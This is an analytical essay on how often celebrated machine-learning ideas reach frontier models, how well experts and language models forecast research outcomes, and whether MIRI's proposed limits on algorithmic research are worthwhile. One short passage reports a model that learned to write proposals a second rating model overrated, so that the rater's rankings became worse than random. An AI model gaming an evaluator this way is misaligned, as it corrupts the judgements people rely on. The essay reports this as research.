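| Neural ordinary differential equations (NeurIPS 2018) | a network that changes its signal continuously instead of layer by layer | doubtful: a descendant is used in image and video generators |
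| GPT-3 (NeurIPS 2020) | a very large language model that picks up tasks from a few examples | yes, if it counts as a new method |
| Hypercomplex layers (ICLR 2021) | layers with a fraction of the usual parameters | none |
| Complex query answering (ICLR 2021) | answers to multi-step questions about a database of facts | none |
| EigenGame (ICLR 2021) | a standard statistical calculation recast as a game | none |
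| Mesh-based simulation (ICLR 2021) | a network that simulates physical systems | none |
| Binaural speech synthesis (ICLR 2021) | two-channel sound from a one-channel recording | none |
| Architecture selection (ICLR 2021) | a different way for DARTS-style searches to choose their final design | none |
| Score-based generative modelling (ICLR 2021) | a general account of models that generate data by removing noise | doubtful: image generators |
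| Moser Flow (NeurIPS 2021) | faster training of generative models for data on curved surfaces | none |

The last column is a rough judgement based on what developers have published about their models, not on a search of each model's code. "None" means no known use.

GPT-3 is the most important case. Its design was close to GPT-2's, and one reviewer called the work "simple conceptually" yet "ground-breaking" (NeurIPS, 2020). Making a model larger doesn't count as a capability gain here, because it also takes more compute. But the GPT-3 paper also showed that a large model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. People still use leading models this way, so one could reasonably count this as a method that delivered.

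The other two doubtful cases, neural differential equations and score-based modelling, depend on whether image and video generators count as frontier models. In 2022 researchers at Meta published flow matching, a way to train the continuous generative models that the paper on neural differential equations had introduced. The researchers included Ricky Chen, an author of that paper, and two of the inventors of Moser Flow, so flow matching can also be linked to Moser Flow, though less strongly. Meta later used flow matching to train its video generator, Movie Gen. Score-based modelling is part of the research behind diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. Both ideas would count under the broader definition of the frontier, which includes the best models in a specialised field, but not under the narrower one used here.

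| How the doubtful cases are treated | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ten new methods, general-purpose models only | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| GPT-3 added | 1 of 11 | 2% to 38% |
| GPT-3 and the four algorithms with proofs added | 1 of 15 | 1% to 30% |
| GPT-3 added, image and video generators count | 3 of 11 | 10% to 57% |

On the narrow definition, the count suggests that most prize-winning methods don't reach frontier language models within five to eight years. The sample is too small to support much more than that. It can't show whether prize-winners do better or worse than ordinary published modifications, because the intervals overlap almost completely.

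### What happened to 101 promising medical findings

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) is a larger study of the same question in medicine, with a longer follow-up. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched six major basic science journals for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002, about twenty years later.

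| Stage reached by October 2002 | Findings | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| at least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| in wide clinical use | 1 | 1% |

The last row follows the wording of *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, a later article that reports the same counts. As with the transformer re-tests, the rate depends on how success is defined, and it differs by a factor of 27 between the first row and the last. The 95% interval for the share of findings licensed (five) is 2% to 11%, much narrower than any available for machine learning.

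The 5% shouldn't be carried over to AI, because a new treatment has to be safe in people and win a licence, and a trial can take years, while a developer can try a new activation function in days. The promises also came from the articles themselves, so the articles are more like papers that claim a gain than ideas that others hailed. Machine learning researchers could still copy the method. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues selected articles for what they promised rather than for what came of them, followed them all for about the same time, and reported several levels of success. A similar study in machine learning could take every paper from one year that claimed to improve language models and look for each method in the models published over the next ten years. It would mostly take patience, since the papers and the code of open-weight models are public.

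### Biases in the counts

An early count misses late successes. Suppose 20% of hailed ideas eventually deliver, with half of those successes coming within five years and 90% within twelve. A count would then give 10% after five years and 18% after twelve. The prize-winners in this count are nearly five to nearly eight years old, and sparse attention took about that long to spread through leading models.

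In medicine the waits are longer. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited study in people. A table in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* gives 14 to 44 years for the middle half of cases, and notes that the researchers started from highly cited studies and worked backwards. Their figure therefore covers only ideas that succeeded, and doesn't show how many others were still waiting. The 2003 study helps a little, because it found that a promising technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. Nobody seems to have measured a comparable cut-off for machine learning.

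Undisclosed adoption also lowers the observed rate. If a closed laboratory were using one of the ten prize-winning methods, the true rate would be 10% rather than the observed 0%.

Choosing cases by their outcome can also make the success rate look too high. NeurIPS, for example, gives a Test of Time award to a paper about ten years old. According to NeurIPS, the organisers in 2020 shortlisted the 12 most cited papers from three past conferences and had 64 senior reviewers vote. The winner was Hogwild!, a method that lets many processors update a model at once without waiting for each other. Every paper on such a shortlist has already succeeded in some sense, so the award can identify influential ideas but can't show how many promising ones disappeared.

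### Most of the gain comes from a few changes

Even an accurate success rate would weight all successes equally, so the transformer would count no more than SwiGLU, with its factor of 1.17. Gundlach and colleagues used two kinds of experiment to try to measure how unequal the gains were.

For the small changes, they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Besides SwiGLU, they tested rotary position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text and reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Normalising signals before each operation instead of after it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87, and using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The choice between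 common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

These factors also don't simply multiply when changes are combined. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, the product of the separate gains predicted a factor of 3.55, but the curves they fitted to models of different sizes gave 1.33, and individual training runs gave 2.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because nothing else fits it. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, gave less than a factor of 10 at this small scale.

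The second kind of experiment was the comparison across model sizes in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It also included a transformer with 2017-style components, which improved almost as steeply as the modern one (an exponent of 0.089 versus 0.093), so the later components barely changed the slope.

Besides the move from LSTM to transformer, one other change depended strongly on scale, and it was not a new design. It concerns how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this starved models of data, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Training takes roughly

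C = 6 · N · D

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues use a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for 2023. At that budget, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, and the 2022 rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A model sized by the 2022 rule can reach the same loss as the 2020 rule's model with 3.7 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the formulas published in the two papers and did not test it themselves.

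The table below breaks down the total gain, with each part extrapolated to the same budget. Because gains multiply, the last column uses logarithms to calculate each part's share of the total. The transformer's share, for instance, is log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| from LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7x | 16% |
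| all other changes included | 2.6x | 12% |
| together | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. Matching the transformer's gain would take 37 improvements the size of SwiGLU's, even if they compounded fully.

These results are all based on models with at most 29 million parameters. Training the largest took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to a budget tens of thousands of times larger. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930 instead of 3,360. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter also changes the total a great deal, but the two large changes still make up between 85% and 91% of it if the others stay at 2.6.

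Other assumptions could matter more. Researchers have studied the scaling of LSTMs much less than that of transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning at every size might narrow the gap. Their total is also well below Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 22,000 for the same years. The difference may come from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or many small ideas that nobody has tested. If none of it came from the two large changes, they would account for 72% of the logarithmic gain instead of 88%. The reconstruction also ends in 2023, before most of the progress from reasoning models.

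How concentrated the gains look also depends on what counts as one idea. The transformer combined attention, which translation systems already used, with shortcut connections from image recognition and a recent normalisation method. Splitting its 352 among these parts would make the gains look less concentrated, but nobody knows how to divide it.

Of the papers behind the two large changes, the Chinchilla paper won an award at NeurIPS in 2022, while the transformer paper won no best-paper award in 2017. The count of prize-winners excludes both years, and including 2022 would have added a clear success.

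Small samples are especially likely to miss rare large gains. If 2% of ideas were as valuable as the transformer, a random group of ten would contain none of them 82% of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). Even a random group of 70, the number the two re-tests covered together, would contain none about a quarter of the time. Counts of this size can give a rough idea of how often new methods bring some gain, but they are a poor guide to how often one brings a very large gain.

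## How well success can be predicted before the experiment

A low success rate would matter less if a person, a committee or a language model could pick out the real advances before the experiment. Two numbers measure how well such a judge does this. Sensitivity is the share of real advances that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other ideas that it flags by mistake.

Suppose 10 of 100 new ideas are real advances, and a judge flags 30 ideas at random. On average the result is:

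| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advances | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Duds | 27 | 63 | 90 |

Sensitivity is 3/10, or 30%, and the false-alarm rate is 27/90, also 30%. The two rates are always equal for a judge at chance, so one cannot interpret a high sensitivity without knowing the false-alarm rate. Accuracy can also mislead, because a judge who flags nothing classifies 90 of the 100 ideas correctly but finds none of the advances.

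Most studies don't measure these rates. They show a judge two ideas and ask which will do better, so a coin toss gets 50%. A rough conversion is possible if the judge gives every idea a score, and the scores of advances and duds follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d/√2) and sensitivity = Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and z is the threshold for flagging, measured from the centre of the duds.

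| Pairwise accuracy | Sensitivity at a 10% false-alarm rate | Sensitivity at a 20% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 64% | 22% | 37% |
| 77% | 41% | 58% |
| 90% | 70% | 83% |

A judge who gets 77% of pairs right therefore still misses most advances if only a tenth of the duds may be flagged.

### Experts against a trained language model

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that compared optimisers, report the figures of 64% and 77% in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs. It picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without the training.

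They also recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language processing, to judge 45 of the pairs:

| Judge | Accuracy on 45 pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |

Wen and colleagues' system beat the experts by seven pairs, a margin they call large, but the intervals overlap. There is stronger evidence that the experts had little basis for their choices. An expert agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. The experts spent nine minutes on a typical pair, so they might do better with more time.

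A language model could also score well because it had already read the results. To prevent this, the team made sure at least one idea in each test pair was published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, limited the paper search to earlier work, and kept results out of the summaries. The system also got 63.6% right on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

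The system might also have used shortcuts, such as preferring the newer idea, since new methods usually win in the papers that introduce them. Its accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, but other surface features probably explain part of its success. The team tested hundreds of other possible shortcuts suggested by a language model. On average, the system got 81% right when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser.

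Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards. It got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. Both teams asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a changed answer as wrong, so independent random guesses would score 25%. On papers from 2024 onwards in fields outside language processing, the best trained versions scored only 46% to 49%, close to GPT-5's 46%. The drop suggests that much of the skill was specific to one field, or that some of the older results were already in the models' training data.

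### Ratings before and after the work

Papers mostly describe ideas that worked well enough to publish. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) avoided this selection effect by having researchers carry out 43 ideas regardless of how promising they looked. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, and each project took about 100 hours. Reviewers who didn't know where an idea came from then rated the finished work on the same ten-point scales that earlier reviewers had used for the ideas alone.

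| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas well above the human ideas before the experiments and slightly below them afterwards, although the final difference could be chance. The average ratings for human ideas were stable, but reviewers may still have misjudged individual ideas. In most cases the ratings before and after were only weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting. Even reviewers who knew the field could not reliably predict from an idea on paper how it would turn out a few months later.

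### Do review committees recognise important work?

In 2014 and 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees, which judged them independently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. If the first committee's decisions count as correct, the second had a sensitivity of 48% (it accepted 99 of the 206 papers the first accepted) and a false-alarm rate of 14% (it accepted 96 of the 676 papers the first did not accept).

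The two committees agreed much less on the best papers, which matter more here because they are the ones people hail. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that committees would be perfectly consistent if they accepted papers for having many references. They therefore compared the 2014 review scores with citations seven years later, using the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among 680 rejected papers that they could trace. Reviewers had also answered a separate question about whether a paper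 might have a major impact, and for accepted papers those answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations.

The test is slightly unfair to the reviewers, because the committees had already removed most low-scoring papers, leaving scores that were close together. But one rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

Citations are a poor measure of capability because researchers also cite the methods they beat, and Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations miss adoption by industry. The same problem affects *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which describes a model trained on citation data to judge the potential impact of research. Such a model may learn to predict which ideas researchers will discuss rather than which ones will improve a frontier model.

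### Forecasts by the models of 2026

Recent models do better when the question is narrow. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models picked the better of two machine learning solutions 61.5% of the time after reading an analysis of the data. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) also asked models to predict the size of the effect. They had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small tasks, such as predicting taxi fares, and ran each change once. Five leading models then predicted the new scores from the code and the proposed change.

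The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results (r² = 0.49). The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% of the ideas and accounted for 13% of the variation. The team had asked for changes that would worsen the score as often as changes that would improve it, so 82% is not the accuracy to expect on ordinary proposals.

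Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When the real change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Any forecaster with incomplete information should do this, because part of a very large effect comes from things that nobody could foresee, but it still means that the largest gains will usually be bigger than forecasters expected. The same figures also show slight overconfidence, because a predicted change of one unit went with a real change of about 0.8 (0.49 divided by the fitted line's slope, 0.61).

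The outcome of an experiment remains uncertain even after forecasters have seen how it starts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs. The best language models predicted the rest of a smooth loss curve about as well as a good curve-fitting program, but no method reliably identified the runs that would later fail.

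### Gains that small experiments can't show

All these judges face a limit that has nothing to do with their skill. Imagine a method that breaks even with the baseline at 10^20 FLOP, and whose advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM. Its compute-equivalent gain is then

f(C) = (C / 10^20)^0.28.

The method needs 3.6 times as much compute as the baseline at 10^18 FLOP, so a researcher testing it at that scale would reasonably drop it. But at 10^25 FLOP, the scale of a frontier model, it needs only 1/25 as much, so correctly predicting the small experiment's result would have led to the wrong conclusion about the large one.

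A series of small experiments can predict success better than a single one. At 10^17 FLOP the same method needs about seven times as much compute as the baseline, so a careful researcher would see it catching up. But extrapolating the trend across seven more powers of ten is risky, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates built from small models unreliable. Rankings can change over much smaller increases in scale, as they did between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters in the Tencent re-test. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating the training text 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times at 35 million parameters, but a higher loss at 80 million.

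The limit matters because the two largest measured advances up to 2023, the transformer and the 2022 rule for dividing compute, both depended on scale. Such advances can sometimes be detected early, though, since the transformer already beat the LSTM in small models.

### AI agents that run their own experiments

Prediction may matter less if AI agents can test thousands of ideas without taking up researchers' time, but each experiment still needs compute. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the time to train one model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens at about 45 hours on a leading chip. Testing the 25,600 proposals in their example would take 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million. By the usual formula, each training run uses about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is more than half the compute estimated for all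 the experiments in the transformer paper. A frontier model takes at least 400,000 times as much compute as one of these runs. Agents could therefore find another idea that shows its value at the transformer's original scale, but testing an idea that helps only at frontier scale would still be expensive.

Agents also still propose many changes that don't help. In the same study, 52.5% of the proposals by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol made ordinary text-generating models worse. After GPT-6-sol read the records of 300 real experiments, the share fell to 29.6%, but the average gain didn't rise. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which draws on more than 2,600 experiments, also finds that past results help. Records from the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27.

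Small pilot experiments also help predict which ideas will succeed. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave a research agent a model that chose which candidates to run, and the agent's average score on a benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could run pilots before choosing, the score reached 0.729. Pilots are useful for deciding what to try next, but their results, like those of any small experiment, may not hold at larger scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent took settings from a network of 5.8 million parameters and used them in one of 22 million trained on different images. Several of its earlier findings had reversed, and it rechecked them only after a person told it to.

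A predictor can also lose accuracy once others optimise for its ratings. Lin and colleagues trained one model to write proposals that a second model would rate highly. When the second model's records stayed fixed, its rankings eventually became worse than random, because the first model had learned to write proposals that the second overrated. Running some of the top-rated proposals and adding the real results to the records largely prevented this.

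### The forecast nobody has tested

None of these studies tested whether anyone can predict an idea's effect on frontier models years ahead. Bansal and colleagues used runs that had to finish within 15 minutes. The projects in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* had a three-month limit, and Wen and colleagues asked about results reported in the same papers as the ideas. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years, but they counted citations. Forecasting adoption at the frontier is probably harder than any of these tasks, because adoption also depends on future chips, input lengths and rival methods. The 77% is therefore better treated as optimistic than as typical.

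Researchers could test the longer forecast by recording judgements of new ideas now and scoring them against the models of the 2030s. Measuring a sensitivity near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 96 real advances. If one idea in ten is a real advance, researchers would need to follow about 960 ideas.

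## From a success rate to a decision to restrict

A government that restricts research in advance has to act on a kind of forecast that nobody has tested, but it can work out how accurate the forecast would have to be to justify the restriction.

### Weighing four advances against 28.5 duds

Call the success rate p, the judge's sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f. If a government restricts every idea that the judge flags, the share of restricted ideas that would have delivered is

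p·s / [ p·s + (1 − p)·f ].

This example uses 100 hailed ideas, with p = 5%, s = 80% and f = 30%. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for hailed ideas and frontier models.

| | Restricted | Left free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advances | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Duds | 28.5 | 66.5 | 95 |

Only 4 of the 32.5 restricted ideas, or 12%, would have delivered. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of decision is worth. Let V be the net value of stopping one advance and K the cost of stopping one dud. Restriction beats doing nothing if 4V is greater than 28.5K, so V has to be more than 7.1 times K. In general the condition is

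V/K > (1 − p)·f / (p·s).

For a judge who does no better than chance, s and f are equal, so they cancel and leave (1 − p)/p, or 19. A government that bans all 100 ideas without consulting a judge faces the same threshold, because it stops 95 duds and 5 advances.

The next table shows how the threshold changes with the inputs. The 70% sensitivity figure comes from applying the bell-curve conversion to a judge who gets 77% of pairs right, the best published result for a trained language model. By the same conversion, 80% sensitivity would require getting 83% of pairs right.

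| Success rate p | Judge at chance | s = 70%, f = 30% | s = 80%, f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 42 | 37 |
| 5% | 19 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The success rate affects the threshold more than the quality of the judge does. The two re-tests of transformer modifications gave success rates from 5% to 32%, depending on the criterion, and moving between those values changes the threshold about ninefold. Replacing a coin toss with the better of the two judges changes it 2.7-fold.

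A set of restrictions can pass the threshold as a whole even if some of the individual restrictions are bad decisions. Suppose V is 10 times K. The restrictions in the example are then worthwhile, with a net gain of 4 × 10 − 28.5 = 11.5 in units of K. But a judge who flags 30% of the duds is also flagging ideas that look quite ordinary. On the bell-curve assumption, the least promising flagged idea has about a 1 in 25 chance of being an advance, which is lower than the 1 in 20 chance for an idea picked at random. If the judge flagged only 12% of the duds and 58% of the advances, the net gain would rise to about 17, although about two of the five advances would go unrestricted instead of one.

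Even the more generous judge, with a sensitivity of 80%, has only a 33% chance (0.8^5) of stopping all five advances. The calculation also covers only hailed ideas. The transformer had a mixed reception and won no best-paper award, so a rule that applied only to acclaimed work might not have covered it.

### The argument from overestimation

A natural objection to restriction is that most hailed ideas fail, so restricting them in advance is wasteful. Spelled out, the argument runs:

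1. Most hailed ideas bring no capability gain.
2. Nobody can reliably pick out the exceptions in advance.
3. So most of the ideas that a government restricted would have brought no gain anyway.
4. Restricting such an idea has costs and prevents nothing.
5. So restriction in advance is wasteful.

The evidence moderately supports the claim that most hailed ideas fail. The samples are small, and an idea that seems to fail at first can prove useful years later, as sparse attention did. The claim that judges can't reliably predict which ideas will work is probably right for frontier models, though judges do better than chance on narrower questions. Together, the two claims make it likely that most restricted ideas would have failed anyway.

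But the conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. Nearly all the luggage that airports scan is harmless, but that doesn't make scanning it a waste. The argument also needs the premise that the benefit of stopping a real advance is not many times the harm of stopping a dud. At a success rate of 5%, "many" means 7 or 19, depending on the judge.

Advances can be compared by how much ordinary progress each is worth. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of g brings forward log g / log 3 years of progress. That is about seven weeks for SwiGLU, with a gain of 1.17, and 1.8 years for the transformer, with a gain of 7.2, or nearly 13 times as much. Suppose a regulator thinks the benefit of stopping SwiGLU about equals the harm of stopping a dud. The regulator would then clear the threshold of 7.1 only if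 the advances it caught were, on average, much closer in size to the transformer. Because most advances are small and a few are very large, the average V depends heavily on the rare large ones, and nobody can say how often they occur.

V is the harm an advance would have caused minus the good it would have done, so it can also be negative. Someone who thinks more capable AI is beneficial on balance should therefore reject restriction at any success rate. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this should be enough to make governments act. On that view, a threshold of 19, or even 99, is easy to meet. The decision depends on the success rate only for people whose views fall between these two.

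Banning an idea that would have failed sacrifices no capability, though it has other downsides. If a government had banned capsule networks in November 2017, no known frontier model would be weaker today. This is a problem for the argument from overestimation, because the more confident people are that hailed ideas fail, the less capability they expect a ban to sacrifice.

One drawback of restricting research is the loss of side benefits. An idea that adds nothing to frontier models may still help in medical imaging or speed up a phone's camera software, as architecture search sped up image recognition on phones. Scher and colleagues try to limit this loss in their draft treaty by leaving research on specific applications unrestricted. But people often find applications for a general method only after others have developed it.

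A ban would also keep people from learning which ideas fail. When ARC Prize tested the parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, it found that the celebrated architecture contributed little and that a feedback loop accounted for most of the performance. A ban on the model would have hidden both findings, though a government trying to slow AI down might be glad to hide the second. A ban also removes evidence the government could use to improve its judgment. The government would eventually see which advances it had missed, but even after ten years it couldn't measure how often it had banned duds, because nobody would have finished testing the banned ideas.

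Enforcement is another cost, but it doesn't fit neatly into K because much of it is fixed. Inspectors, courts and secure reporting channels cost money even in a year with no ideas to restrict. If E is this fixed cost, the condition in the example becomes 4V > 28.5K + E. The treaty draft provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Its estimates of how many people might be relevant range from about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, to about 70,000 people who attend the leading conferences, to the tens of millions who may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

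Banning research on an idea that adds little capability could also push talented researchers toward ideas that add more. Researchers devised at least eight alternative routing methods for capsule networks, and if a ban had stopped them, some might have worked on transformers instead.

The effect could be large. If the teams behind all 32.5 restricted ideas start new projects that the rule doesn't cover, and the usual 5% succeed, they produce 1.6 advances. The restriction then prevents a net 2.4 advances instead of 4, and the threshold rises from 7.1 to 12. The effect is much smaller if the same judge screens the new projects. Only 1 in 67.5 of the ideas this judge lets through is an advance, so the teams produce about 0.5 advances and the threshold rises to 8.1. Both calculations assume that every team finds a new project at once and that none leaves the field.

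So a ban on a few famous ideas could easily backfire. Researchers would have fewer alternatives if the ban covered a whole field. Scher and colleagues propose a broad restriction and cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for dealing with the people it displaces. The center, established in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

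### Why MIRI wants to restrict research

The treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Its main measure is a limit on training, under which governments would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, or the equivalent in other chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000.

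Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They want to do it anyway because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on training useless. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^22 in just over four years, without being monitored. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed can do 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks. To keep the same control, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips threefold each year, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

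They also worry about sudden jumps. They estimate that the transformer alone brought a gain of 7.2 times, or around two years of progress, and argue that the next such idea could arrive with little warning. A steady threefold decline would at least give governments time to see the agreement weakening. Finally, a different approach to AI might need so much less compute than today's methods that limits on chips would hardly matter.

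This is a better argument than simply claiming that new ideas are dangerous, because it explains why limits on compute need support from limits on research. It also means that V, the value of stopping an advance, now includes keeping the training limit enforceable for longer, so V depends on whether such a limit exists. A government with no compute limit would have much less reason to adopt the research ban, since developers could keep improving their models with more chips.

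Both figures come from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to 231 of them. In the formula, the loss falls as models grow, as they train on more data, and as time passes, with time standing in for better algorithms. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

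More recent estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run. It estimates an annual fall of 16 to 60 times for capabilities that some model has already reached. However, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP may have improved just 20 times in ten years, less than the 32 times they attribute to Moore's law for hardware.

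These rates give very different lifetimes for the training limit:

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time for 10^24 FLOP to become 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 times | about 15 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 95% interval | 1.8 to 5.3 times | 2.8 to 7.8 years |
| The treaty draft's figure | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| MIRI, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

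The slowest estimate comes from models far smaller than any the treaty would monitor, so it is probably too slow for this purpose. The fastest covers only a short period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that software has progressed very fast but warns that some estimates could change by nearly a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a government that concentrated on hailed designs would miss a major source of progress. The research restriction would also have to cover how developers choose and clean their data, which few people would call a breakthrough.

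The figure for the transformer is just as uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times, or about one to three and a half years of progress at the treaty's rate. Their estimate is nearly the same at 10^22 FLOP (6.6 times) as at 10^25 (7.2 times), largely because their formula gives every transformer the same percentage reduction in loss. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the advantage vary with scale, estimated 77 times for 2017 budgets. A larger jump makes MIRI's warning more serious, but this one is larger because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, which a government can limit.

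Forecasts of dangerous AI on consumer computers need the most caution. Ho and colleagues say their work gives no compelling evidence that anyone could match a very large model with a tiny one by combining all modern improvements. Some improvements may help only at large scale.

### Would a limit on compute be enough?

If the most important ideas work only with a lot of compute, a limit on compute would reduce their benefit without any ban on research. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such limits could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would find it harder to discover and use these ideas.

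*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two simple models. In the usual model, capability is A · T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms can keep raising capability even if T never changes. In a deliberately extreme alternative, algorithmic improvements help only while A is less than T, so capability can't exceed T². With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising A further has no effect.

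The real world is presumably somewhere between the two. The paper calls the evidence against the first model conclusive. That seems too strong, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from models' capabilities, describes the same possibility but leaves the size of the effect to future work. Measuring it would require comparisons at very different amounts of training compute.

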